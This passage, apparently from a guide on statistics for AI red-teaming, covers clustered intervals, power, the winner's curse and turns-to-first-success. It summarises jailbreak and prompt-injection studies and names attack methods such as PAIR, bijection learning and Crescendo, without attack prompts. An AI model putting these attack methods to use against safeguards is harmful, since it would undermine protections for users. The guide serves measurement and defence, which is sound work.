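The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of attempts per goal and r is the correlation between the outcomes of attempts at the same goal. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With m = 15 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2, so 600 attempts carry about as much information as 115 independent ones. The effective sample size would be 600 if r were 0 and 40, one for each goal, if r were 1.

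With 115 as the sample size in Wilson's formula, the interval for the 8% rate becomes 4.3% to 14.4%, more than twice as wide as before. Kaur cautions that this substitution is only a first approximation and that a beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own success rate, is more rigorous.

A team can estimate r from its log. If attempts at the same goal were independent, two of them would both succeed with probability p², where p is the per-attempt success rate, so the correlation is (all-2 rate − p²) / (p(1 − p)). Method C had a per-attempt rate of 15% and an all-2 rate of 11.25%, which gives (0.1125 − 0.0225) / 0.1275, or about 0.7. With five attempts per goal, the design effect is 3.8, so method C's 200 attempts give about as much information as 52 independent ones. A correlation of 0.3 for the three methods together is plausible because a goal that is easy for one method may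 be hard for another.

Ordinary benchmarks show similar effects. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard error, which determines the width of the interval, for Anthropic models on three tests. It grew by a factor of 1.1 on one set of reading questions, about 3 on another, and 1.88 on MGSM, which contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Squaring the MGSM factor gives a design effect of about 3.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.28.

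Reruns of the same prompt also form clusters. Monteuuis and colleagues treat the five runs of each prompt as independent when they calculate intervals. If runs of the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 results would give about as much information as 1,700 independent ones, and the correct interval would be about 1.7 times as wide.

Rates by goal, such as the 14 out of 40, avoid this problem, but the goals themselves can still be too similar. Benchmark writers often produce many requests from a few templates, and Kaur shows that even a small correlation between results from the same template matters. With 25 requests per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 500 requests give as much information as about 147 independent ones.

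Kaur gives an example of a published result that readers can't correct for clustering. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for this rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

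### Resampling by goal or by tester

The most practical way to allow for clustering is to resample whole goals, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap. For the invented exercise, it works as follows:

1. Draw 40 goals at random from the 40 in the log, putting each one back after drawing it. Some goals will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. For every goal drawn, take all 15 of its attempts together.
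3. Calculate the success rate from this new set of 600 attempts.
4. Repeat the procedure 10,000 times, sort the rates, and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the interval.

The team doesn't have to estimate r, because each goal's successes and failures stay together. The same procedure works for ASR@K or the difference between two systems. For method C's 15% rate, it gives an interval of roughly 6% to 25%, compared with 11% to 21% from Wilson's formula, which treats the 200 attempts as independent.

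Bowyer and colleagues found that when there are few results, ordinary bootstrap resampling gives intervals that are too narrow, as the normal approximation does. If a log contains no successes, every resample also has a success rate of zero, so the interval has no width. In their simulations of clustered data, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was reliable at every sample size they tried.

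Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in most cases and gives a formula for clustered standard errors, which *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can calculate. That advice suits benchmarks with hundreds of clusters. With only 40 goals, a team should treat the uncertainty estimate from either method as a minimum, and use the Bayesian model if a decision depends on the exact limits of the interval.

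In exercises with human testers, the tester is often the more important cluster. Someone who discovers a productive approach will reuse it on goal after goal, while a colleague may find nothing all day. Suppose 12 people make 50 attempts each, and two attempts by the same person have a correlation of only 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 600 attempts give about as much information as 102 independent ones. The team should resample testers, keeping each person's attempts together. If several testers attacked the same goals, a cautious team can resample by tester and by goal separately and report the wider interval.

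More attempts by the same 12 testers would help very little. If each made 500 attempts, the 6,000 attempts would be equivalent to about 118 independent ones. Recruiting another 12 testers to make 50 attempts each would double the effective sample to about 203.

### How many goals a before-and-after test needs

Suppose a developer changes a chatbot's safety training and wants to know whether the attack success rate fell. The statistical power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. Testers often aim for 80% power, with a 5% risk of announcing a change when there was none. If they use different goals before and after, the number needed in each round is approximately:

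n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates before and after. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the power. For a fall from 10% to 5%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 goals per round. These have to be separate goals with one result each, such as "reached within five attempts", rather than 43 goals with ten attempts each.

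With 40 goals per round, the invented team would have 80% power to detect an improvement only if it were very large, from 35% to about 10%. The sample size needed grows quickly at the low rates of well-defended systems. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per round, or about 3,680 with a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall. With the one-sided test, AdvBench's 520 prompts give 23% power to detect that fall.

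Testing the same goals in both rounds can reduce the number of goals needed. Only goals whose result differs between rounds show the direction of any change in the attacker's success rate. Let b be the share of goals the attacker reached only before the change and c the share reached only after it. The success rate falls by b − c, and the number of goals needed is about 7.85 × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)².

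The table applies this formula to three ways in which the rate could fall from 10% to 5%.

| How the two rounds relate | Reached only before | Reached only after | Goals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results are unrelated | 9.5% | 4.5% | about 430 |
| Some goals are hard in both rounds | 7% | 2% | about 275 |
| The change only removes successes | 5% | 0% | about 150 |

The last figure is slightly low, because the formula is less accurate when the team expects only seven or eight changed results. Still, testing 150 goals twice takes 300 tests, whereas two separate samples of 430 take 860. *evalci* can simulate such cases, with a setting for how many items are equally hard for both models.

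The gain from pairing depends on whether the same goals tend to be hard in both rounds. Miller expects this even between unrelated models and recommends paired comparisons wherever possible. If goals that were easy in the first round tended to be hard in the second, a paired test would need more goals than an unpaired one.

Reports often leave out the information that a paired test needs. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a claim that OpenAI's o1 model gave fewer harmful answers than existing models and refused fewer harmless requests. They compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimating the counts from a published chart. On 313 harmful requests, o1 responded correctly to 274 and Claude to 247, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On 250 harmless requests, the counts were 232 and 222. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise about 12% of the time, so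 the public data did not establish that o1 refused fewer harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues add that larger internal tests did support the original paper.

Their calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both models received the same prompts. On the harmless requests, o1 made 18 mistakes and Claude made 28. If Claude also got all 18 of o1's prompts wrong, the models differ on only ten prompts, all in o1's favour, and the 12% becomes about 0.2%. If the models never failed on the same prompt, the figure becomes about 14%. The totals are consistent with both cases, and a table of results for each prompt would show how many mistakes the models shared.

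Reusing goals also carries a risk, because a developer who has seen the first round may have fixed those particular requests by adding them to the training data or to a filter. The paired test would then correctly show that the attacker reaches fewer of these goals, even if similar goals were as easy to reach as before. Keeping the list from the developer or adding new goals in the second round guards against this.

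### A random sample of goals, or a fixed list

All the intervals so far treat the tested goals as a random sample from a larger population. Miller makes this assumption explicit for benchmark questions, and Chouldechova and colleagues make it when they treat harmful requests as draws from a goal distribution. Sometimes, though, the tested goals are the whole population. A bank may have 40 actions that its AI agent must never take, and want to know only how often attacks cause them. Because no other goals could have been tested, the interval covers only the variation between reruns.

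The variance of an average success rate has two parts, one from the choice of goals and one from the randomness of each attempt. Method C's 15% rate had a resampling interval of about 6% to 25%, which reflects both parts. If the 40 goals are fixed, only the randomness of the attempts remains, and the interval shrinks to about 12% to 18%. That is somewhat too narrow, because the calculation assigns no randomness to goals where all five attempts succeeded or all five failed, even though new attempts could turn out differently.

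Repeating attempts reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the answers. In an example by Miller, the questions' chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A second run of every question cuts the total variance by a third, but even unlimited reruns can't cut it by more than two thirds. Reducing it further requires new questions.

Reruns can differ even when the model's randomness setting is zero. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at that setting. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. So a tester with a fixed list of prompts still needs several runs to find out how much the rate varies.

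People usually write the goals on a red-team list by hand or choose them because they look promising, so most lists are neither random samples nor complete populations. The narrow interval then applies only to those goals, and the wide one is valid for other goals only if the listed ones are typical of them. If the team picked the 40 goals most likely to succeed, the true rate for all the goals it might have tried could be well below 22%, the lower end of the interval for 14 out of 40.

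## Breakdowns by category and the success rate of the best attack

Reports break the overall success rate down by harm category or attack method to show where a system is weak, and readers tend to look at the highest number. *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK* (Fox, 2025) gives a typical breakdown. Fox, a developer at Microsoft, scanned a shopping assistant for a fictional outdoor store. When the assistant ran on Hermes 3 3B, a small open model, 7 of 56 attacks succeeded.

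| Category | Successful attacks | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and unfairness | 0/16 | 0% | 0% to 19% |
| Self-harm | 5/16 | 31% | 14% to 56% |
| Sexual content | 1/12 | 8% | 1% to 35% |
| Violence | 1/12 | 8% | 1% to 35% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, as in the previous section. Fox explains the self-harm rate by suggesting that the developers presumably gave the model fewer training examples about self-harm, if they trained it to avoid harmful answers at all.

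The counts are weak evidence for that explanation. The self-harm interval overlaps the other three, and it is too narrow because the scanner sends the same question in several versions. All 16 attacks of moderate complexity used a single rewording method, so the scan probably had only 16 different questions, four per category. If the results for two versions of a question were correlated at 0.3, the 16 self-harm attacks would give about as much information as eight independent ones, and the interval would run from 11% to 64%.

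Fox picked out self-harm after seeing the results, and a high rate in any other category would have prompted an explanation too. The relevant figure is therefore the chance that at least one of the four categories reaches self-harm's 31%. If all four were equally vulnerable and the seven successes fell at random among the 56 attacks, that chance would be about 10%, and it would be higher if successes cluster on particular questions. The chance that self-harm in particular would get five or more successes is only 1.6%, but using that figure would overstate the evidence for a real difference.

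### Why the highest rate in a table is usually too high

Suppose a team tries 20 attack methods on 50 goals, and every method has a true success rate of 10%. Each method succeeds on five goals on average, but has a 5.8% chance of succeeding on nine or more. The chance that at least one of the 20 methods succeeds on nine or more is 1 − 0.942^20, or about 70%. The highest observed rate averages 18.5% over many such exercises, even though every method's true rate is 10%.

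| Methods | Goals per method | True rate of every method | Average of the highest observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 10% | 15.1% |
| 20 | 50 | 10% | 18.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 10% | 21.9% |
| 20 | 500 | 10% | 12.6% |

The excess of the best attack's measured success rate over its true rate grows with the number of methods and shrinks with the number of goals, so it is largest in fine breakdowns. Microsoft's default scan has 24 combinations of category and attack version, with ten attempts each. If the true rate were 10% in every combination, the highest measured rate would be about 31% on average. These figures assume that the results are independent. The excess is smaller if all the methods tend to succeed and fail on the same goals.

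Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow for it. With 20 methods and 50 goals, the winner reaches ten or more goals in 39% of exercises. The usual 95% interval for ten out of 50 is 11% to 33%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. The winner's interval therefore misses the true rate about 39% of the time instead of 5%.

Real attack methods differ in strength, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) splits the winner's score into a real advantage and a "selection premium" due to luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which deals with AI systems that repeatedly keep the best-scoring of several proposed changes, gives a formula for the second part:

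average overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured rates, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per candidate (1.87 for 20 candidates).

With 50 goals and a true rate near 10%, chance gives the measured rates a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points. If the true rates of the 20 methods vary by the same amount around an average of 10%, half of the variance in measured rates comes from real differences between methods, and the standard deviation of the measured rates (σ) is 6.0 points. The highest measured rate is then on average 6.0 × 1.87, or 11.2 points, above the mean. Half of that lead is due to chance, so a top method that scores about 21% has a true rate of about 16%.

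The winner may also not be the strongest method. In this example, the strongest of the 20 has a true rate of about 18% on average. The measured 21% is therefore more than five points above the chosen method's true rate, but only about three points above the strongest method's. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that researchers have used both differences to define the winner's curse. A paper that promotes a new attack needs the first, while a defender is usually more interested in the second. *Valuing Winners* also predicts that uncorrected estimates will do well if the only task is to choose a winner. A team deciding which method to investigate next can therefore take the one at the top of the table, as long as the methods have had similar numbers of attempts.

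The same bias can affect a single method if the team reports it only when it beats an existing one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a change that makes things worse by one standard error. A single measurement of that change is unbiased, but when it happens to show an improvement, it is too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average.

Picking the highest rate also favours methods whose failures the judge counts as successes. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of eight attacks, the best attack's success rate against Llama 2 7B was 92% under the keyword rule, 60% under the trained classifier and 30% under the Qwen3 judge. The best attack was different under each judge. Under the keyword rule it was translation, the attack for which that rule was least reliable. A tester should therefore read the responses counted as successes for the top-ranked method first.

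### Retesting the winner and correcting its rate

The simplest remedy is to rerun the winning method on goals that weren't used to choose it. If the winner reached nine of 50 goals and its true rate is 10%, it will reach about five of 50 new ones. The retest takes 50 attempts, while the original exercise took 1,000. Rerunning the method on the same 50 goals is less useful, since it may have won partly because those goals happened to suit it.

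*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes prompt-injection tests that separated development from testing in this way. The tests targeted an AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A red team developed new attacks on a random subset of the tasks in a simulated office, then tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in simulations of travel, banking and the chat program Slack. If the team used the test tasks to decide which new attack was strongest, luck made the 81% slightly too high, but it can't account for a 70-point gap.

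Where a retest is impossible, a report should at least disclose how many methods and settings the team tried, including any it dropped, and whether it chose and measured the best one on the same goals. For the invented exercise, one sentence would be enough: "Method C had the highest rate of the three methods we tried, on the same 40 goals." Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the best rate on the original requests from the best rate on new requests. They also point out that the best rate generally rises with the number of options, so a maximum over three methods isn't comparable with a maximum over 50.

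Shrinkage is a way to improve the whole table. It moves each rate towards the overall average, and it moves rates from small samples furthest. In a simple version, the tester adds k imaginary attempts to each category, which succeed at the overall rate p:

adjusted rate = (successes + k × p) / (attempts + k)

The tester can estimate k from how much the rates vary beyond what chance would produce. For Fox's four categories, a standard calculation gives a k of about 8. The self-harm rate then falls from 31% to (5 + 1) / (16 + 8), or 25%. The hate and unfairness rate rises from 0% to 4%, and the other two rise from 8% to 10%. Four categories are too few to estimate k well, and the calculation ignores the repeated questions, so the right amount of shrinkage could be much larger.

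Full statistical models estimate the amount of shrinkage and the uncertainty together. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work, compared statistical models that treated its five tasks separately with ones that shared information between tasks. The researchers chose a model that shared information because it better predicted results left out of the fit. *DEPART* (2026) uses the same approach to compare language models across languages and benchmarks, where many combinations have only one trial.

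Shrinkage also pulls genuine outliers towards the average, which is a drawback in security work. A category with three successes in three attempts may contain a serious vulnerability that the team has barely explored. The adjusted rates are useful for ranking categories, but the report should print the raw counts beside them. Every confirmed success still needs attention.

A tester who wants to claim that one method stands out can correct for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk of error by that number. With 20 methods and an overall risk of 5%, each interval has a permitted risk of 0.25%, so 3.02 replaces 1.96 in Wilson's formula. The interval for ten successes in 50 attempts widens from 11%–33% to 8%–41%, and the interval for the top-scoring method misses the true 10% in about 6% of exercises instead of 39%.

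Bonferroni can be more conservative than necessary when one method is far ahead, since the weak ones had little chance of winning. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose a "zoom correction" that adapts to the amount of selection bias. It remains valid when the methods' results depend on each other, as they do when all of them attack the same goals.

### The attacker also chooses the best attack

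These corrections may seem to miss the point of a security test, because a real attacker won't choose a method at random. On this view, the test should measure the success rate of the strongest method, not the average over 20 methods. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Attacker Moves Second* and support it with attacks adapted to 12 published defences. Most of the originally reported success rates were near zero, and most of the new rates were above 90%.

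Correcting the best method's measured rate for luck is compatible with this view, because an attacker benefits only from the method's true rate. If all 20 methods have a true rate of 10%, an attacker who reads the report and picks the one that scored 18% will succeed on 10% of their own goals.

A more serious problem for the defender is that the strongest attack may be missing from the test. The 11% in NIST's experiment was already the highest success rate among the existing attacks, and a red team that studied the particular model raised it to 81%. A reported maximum can therefore be too high because of luck and too low because of missing attacks, and the two errors need not cancel out. Retesting on new goals removes only the error due to luck. Finding the missing attacks requires stronger attackers or more time.

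Open competitions are one way to find stronger attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on one in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Participants broke every model at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count all attempts, including failed experiments and those by the weakest participants, so a skilled attacker's rate could be much higher.

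The competition also showed that attacks from an existing collection may be too weak. According to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. The organisers published 95 successful attacks on Qwen, an open model, and none of them worked on any of the closed models. A tester who ran only those 95 against a closed model could correctly report a best-attack rate of zero even if other attacks would work on it.

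### One best method, any method, or the best method for each goal

"Best attack" can mean different things, even when every method has had the same number of attempts. In the invented exercise, method C alone reached 22.5% of the goals within five attempts. The three methods together reached 35%, which is the success rate for an attacker who tries all three.

The gap between the best attack's success rate and the rate from trying every attack can be much larger. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a paper about a software library for testing image classifiers, gives an extreme case in which each attack works on exactly one example, and no two work on the same one. With ten attacks and ten examples, the best attack has a success rate of 10%, but an attacker who tries all ten succeeds on every example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends that testers take the best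 attack for each example instead of the best attack overall. It adds that in practice the two results are often very close.

They were not close in the jailbreak tests by Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. The researchers tried versions of two attack methods on 100 harmful requests. The first, PAIR, has a language model refine its prompts in response to the target's replies. Each version used one of three sets of instructions and ran for up to three rounds. The second, bijection learning, teaches the target a code and then sends the request in that code. The researchers tried it with 36 combinations of settings.

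| Attack method and target | Versions | Best single version | At least one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 3 | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 3 | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 43% |

Maple and colleagues call the last column "union coverage" and argue that defenders should use it to decide what to fix. A developer who blocked only the best version of bijection learning on Llama 3.1 could leave 26 of the 100 requests open to other versions. But part of the increase from 17% to 43% comes from allowing 36 attempts per request instead of one. To find out how much the variety of settings contributed, the researchers would also have to run the best version 36 times on each request.

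They also propose a measure of how typical the best version is, which is the best rate minus the average rate, divided by the best rate. A value of 0 means that all versions are equally good, and a value near 1 means that most are far worse than the best. For bijection learning on Llama 3.1 it is 0.84, because the average rate is only 2.7%. But the average, and therefore the measure, depends on which versions the researchers included. On Llama 3.1, 24 of the 36 versions never succeeded. Without them the average would be 8.1% and the measure would fall to about 0.52, although the attack would be the same.

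Their PAIR result on Mistral also depends on which versions are included. The published value of 0.42 averages over one, two and three rounds of refinement. If all three sets of instructions get three rounds, it is 0.14. Most of the apparent unevenness therefore comes from including attacks that had fewer rounds. Maple and colleagues accept that the best rate is the correct summary of the strongest single version, but want the other figures printed beside it. A list of the rates for every version is more useful than the ratio because readers can decide which versions an attacker would consider.

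The third meaning of "best attack" is the best method for each goal, chosen after the results are in. If each goal is counted only as reached or not, this gives the same 35% as trying every method. An attacker without hindsight needs up to 15 attempts at each goal to achieve that rate. Describing the 35% as a rate "within five attempts" would assume that the attacker knew in advance which method suited which goal.

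Choosing the best method for each goal after seeing the results also raises the per-attempt success rate. Method C succeeded in 15% of its attempts, but A or B reached five goals that C missed. Suppose that on each of these five, the better of the two succeeded twice in five attempts, and that neither beat C on any goal C reached. Taking the best method for each goal then gives 40 successes in 200 attempts, or 20%. The winner's curse affects the choice for each of the 40 goals, so adding more goals would not reduce the bias. If all three methods had a 10% chance on every attempt at every goal, choosing the best of the three after five attempts each would give an average of about 21%.

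A tester can split the attempts to fairly estimate what such an attacker gains. The tester uses the first two attempts with each method to choose a method for each goal, then calculates the success rate from the last three attempts with the chosen method.

### When the mix of goals changes

Comparing overall success rates can mislead even when every category has enough attempts. Suppose a team divides its attack goals into those the chatbot usually resists and those it often fails to resist. The developer improves the chatbot after the first round, and the team sensibly concentrates its second round on the goals the chatbot often failed to resist.

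| Goals | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to resist | 8/80 (10%) | 2/25 (8%) |
| Hard to resist | 12/20 (60%) | 30/75 (40%) |
| All | 20/100 (20%) | 32/100 (32%) |

The attack success rate fell in both groups, but the overall rate rose from 20% to 32% because hard-to-resist goals made up three quarters of the second round, up from one fifth of the first. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

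The team can compare the rounds by applying the same mix to both. With the first round's mix, the second-round rate is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 40%, or 14.4%, compared with 20% before. With the second round's mix, the rate falls from 47.5% to 32%. Both calculations show an improvement, but its size depends on the mix, so the report has to state which mix it used. The improvement in the first group is also uncertain, since the interval for 2 out of 25 is 2% to 25%.

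An overall figure can also hide deterioration. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a model to be fairer about one attribute makes it less fair about others. The overall results showed no such effect, but separating the questions by context revealed significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

Comparisons between attack methods have the same weakness if testers choose their own methods. In Gandalf, an online game, players try to get a language model to reveal a password, and the defences vary by level. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) warns that the raw success rate for a type of attack also depends on which model, level and version of the game players faced. If players save a technique for the hardest levels, it will look weak even if it is the only one that works there. The researchers instead estimate what would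 happen if attackers facing randomly chosen combinations of level and model had to use a given type of attack.

This adjustment needs enough data for every combination. For attacks that disguise the text of the request, the researchers had too few attempts to adjust for the model, so they could adjust only for the level. A team planning its own exercise can avoid most of the problem by trying every method on the same goals, with the same number of attempts on each.

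### Requests that don't test their category

A category rate also depends on whether the requests in it are really forbidden. In the check mentioned earlier, Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests in the "political activities" category clearly violated OpenAI's rules. It was a request for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it in the sample answers they reviewed. A model that refused this request and answered the other nine would have an "attack success rate" of 90% in the category.

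The seven borderline requests show why a label alone isn't enough. OpenAI's rules prohibited campaign material aimed at specific demographic groups. One request asked for campaign material for various groups without mentioning politics, so it could have been about advertising. Others asked how a person might do something that the rules forbade the model to do. Whether an answer to those breaks the rules depends on how broadly one reads "facilitate", a word the rules also used.

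When plain requests, sent without any attack method, succeed very often, either the system is very unsafe or the requests are harmless. Reading ten of them is usually enough to find out which. In the same set of 160 requests, plain requests succeeded 80% to 94% of the time in some categories, including adult content. One adult-content request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the rules would forbid.

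Even when every request is a clear violation, the categories may differ in difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a system a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. This is another reason to doubt the explanation for Fox's self-harm result, since the scanner may have generated four self-harm questions that were easier to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues consider a comparison between categories reasonable if the requests in each come from what users ask a deployed system. The rates then show which kind of harmful request is more likely to get an answer in ordinary use, but not in which category the system would better resist a determined attacker.

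A team without such data can still check its list of requests before the exercise. Someone who didn't write the requests should mark each one as clearly forbidden, borderline or allowed under a dated version of the rules. The team should then calculate the category rate from only the clearly forbidden requests and report the borderline ones separately. In the "political activities" category, this would have left a single request, which is too few for a percentage.

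## Turns, attempts and cost before the first success

A success rate doesn't show how much work each success took, so many reports add a count of turns, attempts, hours or dollars. Reports that count turns need to separate the total from the number before the first success. The total of 2,400 turns in the invented exercise measures how much testing was done, and a bigger budget would have raised it without any change in the chatbot. The number of turns before the first success in each conversation can measure the chatbot's resistance, but only if the report also accounts for conversations with no success.

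### When a low average means a weak defence

Dreadnode argues that a model's guardrails offer no meaningful resistance if an attack needs only eight to ten trials per goal on average.

That reading is fair if the attack reached nearly every goal, the tool stopped at each first success, and the limit on trials was well above the average. Dreadnode's example meets the first condition, with success rates of 96% to 100% for the three named methods.

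The stopping rule can determine the average number of attempts. If a tool stops after at most five attempts, its average can't exceed five, even when the target resists every attack. A tool that always runs to its limit will average that limit, even if every first attempt succeeds.

Unreached goals can also dominate the average. In Dreadnode's small campaign against Llama 4 Scout, the one variant that failed used 70 of the 75 trials. The other four all succeeded by the second trial, averaging 1.25 trials. Including the failed variant raises the average to 15, which looks better than Dreadnode's eight to ten. Dreadnode's documentation doesn't specify which of the two averages its chart shows.

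The number of turns and attempts also depends on the design of the attack. In the company's example, Tree of Attacks with Pruning used nearly three times as many trials per goal as either of the other two methods, all against the same model. The tree method tries several versions of a prompt in each round, so one round can use several trials. Crescendo, one of the other two, opens with harmless questions and escalates gradually. If a method like this makes its harmful request in the sixth message, it can't succeed before turn six, even against a model with no defences.

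A tester can measure this minimum by running the same method on a version of the model without safeguards. If the attack takes six turns there and seven on the protected system, the safeguards have added one turn.

### Ten conversations before and after a repair

Suppose a team holds ten conversations with a chatbot, each with a different goal. A conversation ends at the first success or after 20 turns. Four succeed, at turns 3, 4, 6 and 9. The developer then repairs the chatbot and the team repeats the exercise. Only the conversation that succeeded at turn 3 succeeds again, also at turn 3.

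| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Successful conversations | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Total turns | 142 | 183 |
| Mean turns, successes only | 5.5 | 3 |
| Mean turns, failures counted as 20 | 14.2 | 18.3 |

The repair stopped the three slower attacks and left the fastest one, so the mean among successes fell from 5.5 to 3. A reader who saw only this mean might conclude that the chatbot had become easier to attack. A repair that stopped only the fastest attack would have helped less but raised the mean.

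If each failure counts as 20 turns, the mean rises from 14.2 to 18.3, in line with the improvement. These are averages of the turns used out of a possible 20, which statisticians call restricted means. The 14.2 isn't the average number of turns an attacker needs, because nobody knows when, if ever, the six failed conversations would have succeeded. With a limit of 50 turns and no further successes, the two means would be 32.2 and 45.3, so restricted means are comparable only if the limit is the same.

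### Censored results and the cumulative success curve

For each failed conversation, the team knows only that a success would have taken more than 20 turns. Statisticians call such a result censored. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and many of them use a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Applied to conversations, it works as follows:

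1. At each turn with a success, count the conversations that have reached that turn without an earlier success.
2. Find the share of these that also get through this turn without a success.
3. Multiply this share by the shares from all earlier turns. The product estimates how many conversations would still have no success, and one minus the product is the cumulative success rate.

| Turn | Conversations still running | Successes | Share without a success | Cumulative success rate |
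|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% | 20% |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 80% × 7/8 = 70% | 30% |
| 9 | 7 | 1 | 70% × 6/7 = 60% | 40% |

The curve then stays at 40% until turn 20. After the repair, it rises to 10% at turn 3 and stays there.

Simple counting would give the same curve here, because every failed conversation ran to the limit. The method becomes useful when some conversations end early. Suppose two of the six failures lost their connection after turn 5. Six conversations would still be running at turn 6 and five at turn 9. The share without a success would then be 80% × 5/6 × 4/5, or 53%, so the cumulative success rate would be 47%. Counting the two interrupted conversations as failures would give 40%, and leaving them out would give 50%.

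The calculation assumes that conversations ended early for reasons unrelated to their chance of success. This is usually true when a connection drops, but not when testers abandon conversations that look hopeless. The remaining conversations are then more promising, so the curve comes out too high. Suspending an attacker's account is a successful defence, so if the provider had suspended the attacker in those two conversations, the team should count both as failures up to turn 20, and the rate would be 40%.

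The median number of turns to first success is the turn at which the curve reaches 50%. Neither curve reaches 50%, so the report should read "Median not reached within 20 turns; 4 of 10 conversations succeeded." The median of the four successes alone is 5, but a reader given that figure would infer that half the conversations had succeeded by turn 5, when only two of the ten had.

The team can still report other points on the curve. Before the repair, a quarter of the conversations had succeeded by turn 6, while afterwards the curve never reaches a quarter. The team can also report the share of conversations that succeed within a fixed number of turns. The share succeeding within five turns fell from 20% to 10%, and the share succeeding within 20 turns fell from 40% to 10%.

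The flat part of the curve helps set the limit. Before the repair, six conversations ran from turn 10 through turn 20 without a success, a total of 66 turns. Longer conversations of the same kind may therefore add little, and the team might learn more from new goals.

Ten conversations are too few to establish that a real repair worked. Three results changed, all from success to failure. If the repair had no effect, each changed result would be equally likely to go either way, so all three would go in the same direction one time in four.

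OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots the defender's success rate against the attacker's budget. With a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the curve is one minus ASR@n. The attackers adapted their messages over several turns, but the budget counts attempts, so the curve doesn't show how long each conversation lasted. OpenAI tested the model alone, without the finished product's additional safeguards.

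### Cisco's tests with one message and with several

In the Cisco study, the ranking of 15 models changed depending on whether the unit tested was a single prompt or a multi-turn attack. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, sent each model 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. Cisco sells security products, including protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable without extra protection.

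The table shows the eight models whose two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points, plus Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-turn rate. The single-turn rates for the Nova models are calculated from their multi-turn rates and the published differences.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
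| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
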